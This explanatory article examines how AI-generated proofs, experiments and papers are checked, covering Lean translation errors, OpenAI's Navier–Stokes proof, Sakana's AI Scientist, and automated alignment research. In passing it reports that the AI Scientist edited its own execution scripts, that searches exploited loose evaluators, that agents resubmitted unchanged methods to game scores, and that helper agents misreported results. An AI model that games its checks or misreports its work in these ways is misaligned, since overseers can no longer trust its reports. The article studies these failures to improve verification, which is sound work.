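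A definition can cause the same problem. Functions in Lean return a value for every input, so its libraries assign values where ordinary mathematics has none. In Lean, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 3 − 5 if the numbers are natural numbers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, construct an example in which such a default hides an error. A text defines *m* as the smallest natural number for which the equation *x* + *y* = *m* has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because *x* = *m* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation therefore sets *m* to 0 and defines *r* = 1/(*m* + 1) = 1. Lean then accepts a proof that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1, even though *r* is undefined in the original text.

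Neither error involves a faulty proof step, so a better proof checker would not catch either one. Anyone relying on a formal result needs answers to four questions, and Lean checks only whether the proof is valid.

| Question | What can answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel | A product of two primes of the wrong kind passes for a prime of the right kind |
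| Does the formal statement match the problem? | People who read the statement and its definitions | The theorem about primes holds because *p* = 0 |
| Does the formal proof match the written one? | A comparison of the two, lemma by lemma | The paper contains a false step that the Lean proof avoids |
| Is the result new and worth having? | A literature search and the judgment of specialists | The solver reproduces a published solution to an "open" problem |

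### How often translations go wrong

Mistranslated statements are often easier to prove than faithful ones, so they make up a larger share of the statements Lean accepts than of the statements a model translates. Suppose a model translates 1,000 open problems and gets 100 of them wrong. If a prover can prove 5 percent of the faithful statements and half of the mistranslated ones, Lean will accept proofs of 45 faithful statements and 50 mistranslated ones. The share of mistranslated statements would rise from 10 percent of the translations to about 53 percent of the accepted results.

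In Dong and Ma's sample of 20 unproved statements, four were inaccurate translations, which gives a rough idea of the error rate before this selection. But the sample leaves out statements that the prover had proved, so it misses the mistranslations that make a theorem trivial.

A much larger project did worse. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in the spring of 2026, Meta announced it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users who opened the files objected. Meta said it had formalized 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one statement without a fatal error and put the accurate share at 0 percent. Brian Nugent reported that in the algebraic geometry folder, the system had proved what Lean's library Mathlib already contained and had failed on everything else. These comments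 cover individual books, not a random sample of the 45,000 declarations. But the project did check its translations for faithfulness, mainly using other AI models.

Some problems are also hard to state formally. The collection of Millennium Prize statements labels its versions of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and not valid targets. A solver given one of these without that label might prove it and appear to have solved the prize problem.

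### Auditing a formal statement

One common check is back-translation. A second model, which has not seen the original problem, translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This works well when the formal statement is about the wrong object, such as odd numbers instead of primes, but is less reliable when the statement resembles a famous theorem, because the second model may write down that theorem instead of translating the formula. The faulty statement about primes would probably be mistranslated this way. Bastounis and colleagues raise the same objection to back-translating entire proofs, since somebody would then have to check that the new translation is faithful too.

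A developer can also test a statement's consequences. Setting *n* = 100 in the correct theorem about primes should immediately yield a prime greater than 100 with remainder 1. The faulty one yields only that some number meets a condition, and that number may be 0. If a theorem has several hypotheses, the developer can ask for one object that satisfies all of them. If no such object exists, the hypotheses contradict each other and the theorem is true only because it never applies. The developer can also run a simple automatic prover on the statement for a few minutes, because a supposedly deep conjecture that the prover settles at once is probably a mistranslation. These tests need no reference solution and take little enough computation to run on every statement in a loop, but each catches only the kind of mistake it was designed to catch.

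The most reliable check is for a specialist to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This can take far less time than reading the proof. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but the theorem is just that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, which a reader can compare with one line of Lean. A statement about fluids takes longer to check because it uses derivatives, integrals and several kinds of smoothness, and the reader has to follow any definition that does not come from a well-tested library. Once people have approved a statement, a program can confirm that a submitted proof proves exactly that statement, so nobody has to search the proof files for an altered definition. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files include instructions for running one such program, Comparator.

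Authors can make this reading easier by listing what their theorems leave out. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formalization of existence theorems for the Navier–Stokes equations, states that it does not claim uniqueness of the solutions, or smoothness beyond certain stated properties. A reader who sees "existence" and "Navier–Stokes" together then knows that the project does not solve the prize problem.

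Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every definition like that of *m* above, whether the number exists. This problem is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which is already impossible to solve in general. But their result is about all possible definitions together, and a single definition can be easy to check. In the example with *x* + *y* = *m*, a reader sees within seconds that the number does not exist. A translation system could also refuse any definition for which it has no proof of existence. It would reject some sound texts, but it would not let this kind of error through.

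### Checking the written argument

Even when a theorem is translated perfectly into Lean, a machine-checked proof of it is little evidence that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-6 Astra, to put a short argument into Lean. The argument was meant to prove the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. It factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 this gives −1 and the original gives 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and it compiled even though the argument ChatGPT had been asked to formalize was wrong.

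This happens because the model writes a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then runs Lean and revises until Lean accepts the proof. Nothing in this translation loop rewards the model for keeping to the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can finish only by finding a different one. The repair helps a user who wants a true theorem but misleads one who wants to know whether the written proof is correct.

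A developer can require the Lean proof to follow the written steps. In *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions* (Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues, 2026), the solver writes its solution as a chain of small lemmas, each with explicit premises and a single conclusion. A second model translates each lemma into Lean, and a script checks that no important information was lost. A third model proves the lemmas one at a time, and further scripts link them. If any lemma fails, the system rejects the whole solution.

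Sazonova and colleagues found false accepts only on very easy problems, such as finding the greatest common divisor of three numbers. The solver sometimes failed to write a proper chain of steps, but Lean's automation could prove the result without one. They saw no wrong solution to a harder problem turn into a correct formal proof. However, their problems came from Math-500, a set of competition-style exercises, and their system cannot handle geometry or most advanced mathematics. It also rejects correct solutions that do not fit the required form. On ten easy problems, its fully automatic version was 84 percent accurate, give or take 10 points. A research paper of more than 100 pages would be much harder to force into this form, and every step a specialist considers obvious would need its own lemma.

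### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move by relating a fluid's acceleration to its pressure, its viscosity and any outside force, such as gravity. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth forever or can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had found a flow that starts at rest and develops a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound in finite time. The flow is a vortex that becomes thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

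OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search in which people posed the questions. The company began on September 1, after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the prize problems. Its staff asked some groups of AI agents for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a counterexample. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

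GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified the result in Lean in 17 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) recalls an old estimate that this work takes a person about 40 hours per textbook page. At that rate, 166 pages would take 6,640 hours, or more than three working years. The two figures are not equivalent, because the 17 hours are elapsed time and don't measure how much computing the job took, but a reviewer who had to wait years for a formal proof can now get one within a day.

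The outside force is the part of the statement that most needs checking. Anyone can write down a flow that speeds up without limit, insert it into the equations and calculate the force that would produce it. That force would normally become infinite too, so the flow would prove nothing. The official problem requires the force to stay smooth. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms grow without bound but cancel precisely, leaving a smooth force. If a formal version had omitted the smoothness condition, the theorem would still have been true but would have shown almost nothing.

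OpenAI claims to have proved options C and D of the official problem statement. Option C allows a force, so the result answers a question that the Clay Institute asked, but most specialists had been working on the equations without one. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying, "The most important problem is unsolved." On September 18, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force, and the force it needs is unlike anything in nature. A perfect translation into Lean could not have prevented this disagreement, because it is about whether the official wording captured what mathematicians wanted to know.

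### Two proofs of one theorem

OpenAI published the paper and the Lean files together, and describes the files as formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. Many readers took the files as a check of the paper. On October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study, Bastounis and colleagues, which shows that the files do not correspond to the paper. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team found the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, that OpenAI has confirmed it, and that the study is still a preprint.

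Bastounis and colleagues document two mismatches. One is in Lemma 8.6, which solves a simple equation for a function on a two-dimensional surface and bounds the solution's derivatives by those of a given function *F*. Controlling *m* derivatives of the solution requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* in the paper, but *m* + 5 in the corresponding Lean theorem.

The paper's proof splits *F* into waves. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency *k* has size at most a constant divided by *k* to the power *m* + 4. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies this by *k* to the power *m*, and solving the equation can multiply it by *k* once more, which leaves 1/*k*³. In two dimensions, such terms have a finite sum if the exponent is greater than 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a different auxiliary result, which leaves 1/*k*⁴ but requires *F* to have one more bounded derivative. Since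 *F* is infinitely differentiable, this may make no difference to the final theorem. But the lemma Lean has checked is weaker than the paper's, and mathematicians who want to use the stronger one have to check its proof themselves.

The other mismatch is in a step toward proving that two solutions of the same fluid problem must be identical. The paper bounds an integral involving the difference between the two pressures by a measure of the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version's bound also depends on how sharply the velocity difference varies in space. The paper contains an inequality between these two measures, but it is in the wrong direction to derive the paper's bound from Lean's.

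The two arguments for this step also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a simpler special case and proves it in full. Such mismatches may occur because a paper can cite a difficult theorem in one line, but a Lean proof can use that theorem only after someone has proved it in Lean. A model that only has to pass Lean's check therefore has good reason to avoid it.

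Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper contains an error. Hansen believes that the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. These views are compatible. If people have confirmed that the formal statement is right, the theorem is true whether or not every lemma in the paper is. The paper's lemmas still need the same scrutiny as those in any other 166-page manuscript. How serious the mismatch is depends on what readers expected from the Lean files, which support the main theorem as well as before but do not verify the text that mathematicians will study, cite and adapt.

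The study also suggests that a model could help find such mismatches faster. When the team asked ChatGPT about each of the two places, it identified the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. The team had told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this does not show how well a model would do on a whole paper, or how often it would report a mismatch where none exists. Bastounis and colleagues also expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's proof about fluids without viscosity, but their examination of it is only preliminary.

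### What people have learned from the proof

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that any human had completely verified the proof. According to Mediafax, the Clay Institute has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved and that the proof still needs review.

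Reading the paper has also changed people's understanding of how the proof works. Early reports linked it to a program by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who spent years constructing forces that make fluid equations break down. By mid-October, several groups of reviewers thought that the proof did not follow their approach, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which relays reporting by Scientific American. Gonzalo Cao-Labora, one of the mathematicians quoted, suspects that OpenAI published the proof before understanding it. The formal proof had passed Lean's check more than a month earlier, but that check did not show which ideas the proof used.

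A proof checked in Lean also leaves open who deserves credit. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a related result about fluids without viscosity 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects. OpenAI recognized the other team's priority on that result. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's model benefited from his team's use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies this, and the formal proofs can't resolve the dispute because they would look the same in either case.

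### Checking by special-purpose program

Some problems have answers that a much simpler program can check. One of Epoch AI's open problems is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetry described by the Mathieu group M23. No known technique can find such a polynomial, but a computer can quickly test a candidate. The solver does not have to explain how it found the answer, and nobody has to compare a formal proof with a written one.

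Other problems in the collection require a method that works for every whole number. A program cannot test every number, so it runs the submitted method on numbers that have no known answer and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence that the method works in general, but it is not a proof. Epoch AI allows such tests because they let it include many more problems.

With this approach, the checking program defines the problem, so a mistake in it has the same effect as a mistranslated statement in Lean. Epoch AI tests its programs on variants of the problems with known solutions and has people and AI models review the code. When a program accepts an answer, the result appears on that problem's page, but the headline count goes up only after a mathematician confirms it, so the loop is not fully closed.

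The programs can also usually confirm a solution, such as a polynomial with the required symmetry, but not a proof that none exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at least 10 percent of its problems have no solution in the form requested, and it hopes the share is below 40 percent. A solver that correctly proves that a problem has no such solution has to convince mathematicians in the usual way. Lean could check the proof if somebody can formalize it. Epoch AI says it does not use Lean partly because many fields still lack the necessary foundations there, and partly because even a problem that is easy to state in Lean may require concepts in its solution that are not easy to state.

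A search that runs many times against a special-purpose checking program can also find and exploit flaws in that program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and improve programs, which an evaluator then scores. Its developers have reported that some searches exploited evaluators whose checks were too loose instead of solving the intended problem.

A search can exploit a small gap in an evaluator's tests. Suppose the task is to find a polynomial that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible average, but the evaluator checks for negative values only at every 0.1 from 0 to 1. The polynomial (*x* − 0.05)² − 0.001 passes all 11 tests. Its value is 0.0015 at 0 and 0.1 and higher at the other test points, but it is −0.001 at 0.05, which is not tested. It also has a smaller average than (*x* − 0.05)², which is never negative, so a search that keeps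 the best score will select the invalid polynomial over the valid one. The developer can fix this by making the evaluator calculate the exact minimum, but somebody has to notice the problem first, because the evaluator records the invalid answer as an improvement.

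## Loops that grade experiments instead of proofs

No program can check an experiment's conclusion the way Lean checks a proof. Suppose a model writes a paper claiming that a new training trick makes language models better at arithmetic, because the score on a 1,000-question test rose from 81.0 to 81.6 percent. A program can rerun the test and confirm both scores, but that doesn't confirm the claim, because chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.2 points and the training data may have included some of the test questions. Even when a gain is real, somebody has to judge whether the experiment was a fair test of the idea.

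A developer who wants to close the loop anyway can automate the verdict with a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or with a language model that reviews the finished paper as a conference referee would. Some systems use both.

### The AI Scientist

The Japanese company Sakana AI developed the AI Scientist with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented the system as a step toward fully automated discovery, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes its stages. Language models first propose an idea for machine-learning research. The system then writes code to test the idea, runs the experiments, plots the results and writes a full manuscript with a literature review. An automated peer review then grades the manuscript. Because the same system proposes the idea, tests it and grades the manuscript, it can produce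 a reviewed paper before any human looks at the work.

An error at one stage can pass through all the later ones. If the code accidentally trains on the test questions, the manuscript will accurately report an inflated score, and a reviewer who reads only the manuscript has no way to notice. The developers hope that such a pipeline could one day build up an archive of knowledge, in which case a wrongly accepted manuscript would mislead later projects.

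The developers let the system modify its experiment code inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with a fixed time limit for each run. The system also changed its own execution scripts, which *AI Finds A Way* presents as a case of breaking out of constraints. A solver that can edit the script running its experiment can change the test conditions as well as the idea being tested. Developers therefore have to keep the scoring code out of the solver's reach.

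The second version, from 2025, no longer needed code templates and searched through a branching tree of possible experiments. A further paper on the system followed in 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the second version's manuscripts went to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The human reviewers did not know who had written them. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

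### What a paper review can show

Developers can test an automated reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers, but human reviewers often disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, about half of the variation in scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures fit together if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. For 1,000 papers, that gives:

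| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 125 | 125 |
| First committee rejects | 125 | 625 |

The committees agree on 750 papers, but a program that rejected every paper would also agree with either committee on 750. An automated reviewer that matches human decisions 75 percent of the time could therefore be as consistent as a second committee or useless. As with proofs, the developer has to count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected papers separately. In the table, the second committee accepts 17 percent of the papers that the first rejected (125 of 750), and an automated reviewer should accept no larger a share.

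An automated reviewer could match human decisions perfectly and still miss false results. NeurIPS instructs its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Many conference reviewers are also inexperienced or work in another area, because submissions have grown much faster than the number of experts. A model that imitates their decisions learns which papers look acceptable after a few hours of review.

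Sending machine-written papers to human reviewers avoids the automated grader, but an acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers were submitted. Papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one. Sakana's result is more informative than most because the number of submissions is known. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, but people had helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the reply to the referees.

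### Two research questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, in which the graders were not conference referees but researchers who had already spent months on the same question. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, gave each question to an AI agent and had the papers' authors grade the result. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training.

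One question for the agent was whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable pattern of behavior, can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal parameters. The other concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables such as clinical records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, without knowing the correct answers for the new data.

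Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for up to six days, with $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credit and full web access. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and typeset complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

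The agent working on tables tried several signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal exists. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also built an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On artificial changes in the data, the alarm beat two existing methods and scored 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real changes it scored 0.60, and the paper did not compare it with those two methods there. The other agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its reviewer, David Africa, found that the main traits seemed hand-picked and the experiments seemed chosen after the fact.

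Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data in the final papers. Helper agents had misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent caught every case. The agents also supplied scripts that reproduced all the results. A program could have confirmed every number in both papers without detecting the faults that led Kirgis and colleagues to reject them.

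The automated reviewers identified many of those faults. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer that was given only the finished paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. One of its objections, close to Nguyen's criticism, was that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not prove that all others would fail. But it listed such objections among many minor ones, and it usually returned a "weak reject" when the experts thought the paper clearly should be rejected. A separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. A loop that stopped at the first acceptance from any reviewer would have released those drafts.

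Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how accurate the stricter reviewer is. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To find out, they would need to also test it on some good papers.

The agents responded to the objections mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A solver can't legitimately do this with a theorem, because the statement is fixed, but someone writing an empirical paper can keep narrowing the claim until the evidence supports it. This makes false claims less likely, but it can leave the paper with almost no content. The agent working on tables went further and changed the goal. It was asked for an alarm based on the model's special features, and it argued in its paper that these features don't help. The agents had no option to report failure instead of writing a paper, which may have encouraged this.

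Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the first run by using real data with real changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced a negative result without a new contribution. The evidence is still thin. The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some reviewers were also coauthors of the study, whose core team includes known skeptics of imminent runaway AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, have published the reviews, and plan to test newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5.

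### Alignment research with a fixed target

Automated research goes much better when people have already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to train undesirable behavior out of small open models. The researchers picked ten behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, because they are widely studied and could plausibly occur in a deployed model. They also chose the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each by hand before admitting it.

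Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chose a training method and described it in a short paper without results. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents knew which benchmarks counted toward the score but never saw the test questions.

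For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so uneven results lower it. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third scores 20 percent, whereas the ordinary average would be 28. If even one benchmark score fails to improve, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by improving on only one benchmark. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

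Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents couldn't see, which had to test the same kind of failure with different material. For deception, the agents optimized scores on tests of whether a model lies under pressure, and the hidden benchmark presented new situations with an incentive to deceive. For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't just fitted their methods to the visible tests, though some hidden tests were closer to the visible ones than others. For example, the hidden test for power seeking used other games from the same collection as the visible test.

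Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further testing, so they needed another test that hadn't influenced the choice. They used Petri, in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behavior in the target and another scores the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles in Petri, so a closely related model that may share Claude's blind spots made the final judgment on methods Claude had devised.

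In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and optimized the Petri score directly. The best result from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours was 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Because Petri was the target this time, the 65 percent is weaker evidence of good behavior in new situations than the Petri results in the main study.

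People also had to decide which abilities the agents must not damage. A method failed if it clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But the tests were so small that the check could catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten selected methods passed, even though instruction-following fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The abstract of Anthropic's own edition, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes general capability as preserved, but the other edition's "largely preserving" fits these numbers better.

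### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The people submitted one-shot proposals, though, and never saw a result. The agents could test a method, read the score, study one another's code and try again. Their best score was also the highest of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose every method, human or machine, really closes 20 percent of the gap and noise typically shifts a score by 3 points. The best of about four human ideas per failure would score around 23 percent and the best of 150 machine methods around 28, so the agents would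 appear to win by five points even though their methods were no better.

For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Someone who had seen the first result might have fixed the problem with a small change. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, and the evidence supports that. An agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so even a modest success rate could be worthwhile.

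### Replication and criteria fixed in advance

Hidden benchmarks show whether an improvement carries over to new questions, but not whether the method works for the reason given. Checking the reason requires someone to repeat the experiment, and the easiest way is to rerun the original code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models have become good at this. Their success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

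Rerunning the code also repeats its mistakes. If the original program trains on the test questions, the second run will produce the same inflated score. Replication from scratch means writing new code from the paper's description, and preferably collecting new data, so a mistake would have to be made twice to affect both results. This requires a complete description. Chen and colleagues had a model compare each agent's short paper with the agent's code and reject the paper if it left out an important detail. They also applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. This tests whether the methods work beyond the original models, though the same team ran the tests.

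Repetition can also produce false results if the experimenter keeps only the best run. In the automated-researcher study, a monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. If the evaluator had averaged all runs of the same method, the agents would have had no reason to resubmit, and any extra runs would have made the scores more accurate.

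Fixing the criteria in advance prevents agents from adjusting them to fit the results. Chen and colleagues froze each short paper before training began, so an agent could not invent a new explanation after seeing the result. People had also fixed the scoring rule, so an agent could not redefine success the way the agent working on tables did. Hidden data was still necessary as a second safeguard because agents made many attempts at the same target.

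People can fix a scoring rule only for something they already know how to measure, which narrows the choice of questions. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because they could be measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks that are hard to supervise. On these, automated research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A team would then wrongly believe it had made the next AI system safe, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the work.

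### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has also used a model as grader to measure how much of its own research its models do. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure comes from a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

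The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that the researchers sampled 20 percent of activity each week in July. It also reports that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks, so a model sorted the evidence about how much its own family of models contributes.

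If the same procedure produced both figures, the low February figure limits how much of the rise a constant bias could explain. A rater that always mistook a tenth of lesser tasks for AL4 would have reported about 10 percent in February. But the bias may not have been constant. AL4 is easy to rule out when AI does little of the work. By August most tasks were at AL3 or above, where it is much harder to distinguish "large parts under close direction" from "most of it under supervision". A rater that favors Claude in doubtful cases would then have had many more chances to do so. The records may also describe Claude's contribution poorly, which would affect any rater.

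Asking employees instead might not be better. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI risks, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about model use, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

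Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. This supports the claim that Claude contributes a lot, but it does not verify the 26 percent figure, which measures the share of tasks a model leads rather than the speed of progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent from the public report.

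People could check the index itself with fairly little effort. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators with access comparable to what its own employees have. If these evaluators rated a random sample of 300 of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the AL4 share to within about five percentage points and learn whether Claude's ratings tend to be higher or lower than theirs.

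## How many wrong results get through

Precision, the share of accepted results that are correct, depends on the solver as well as the grader. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct (it has nothing to do with circles here), *s* the share of correct candidates that the grader accepts, and *f* the false-accept rate. Out of *N* candidates, π*N* are correct, and the grader accepts π*sN* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are wrong, and the grader passes (1 − π)*fN* of them. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances cancels *N* and gives

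precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

### One pass through 4,000 problems

In a hypothetical run of 4,000 problems, about as many as OpenAI gave its model before the October release, the solver writes one candidate per problem and 10 percent are correct. The grader accepts 90 percent of the correct candidates and 5 percent of the wrong ones. These percentages are invented and don't describe OpenAI's model. The grader therefore accepts 360 of the 400 correct candidates and 180 of the 3,600 wrong ones. Precision is 360/540, or 67 percent, so a third of the accepted results are wrong, even though the grader gave the right verdict on 94.5 percent of the candidates.

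To reach 99 percent precision with the same solver, the grader could accept only about four of the 3,600 wrong candidates, a false-accept rate of about 0.1 percent. Accepting more of the correct candidates hardly helps. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows why by writing the formula in terms of odds, so that a grader multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by *s*/*f*. Here the grader multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 18, which gives 2 to 1. If it accepted every correct candidate, the factor would rise only to 20.

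If *s* and *f* are equal, the factor is 1 and grading achieves nothing. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies this to science in general, extending an argument by Ioannidis about how many published findings are true. It argues that once AI makes false findings look as convincing as true ones, the share of published findings that are true falls to the share of initial hypotheses that were true.

The table shows precision for other values of π and *f*, with *s* still at 90 percent.

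| Share of candidates that are correct | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

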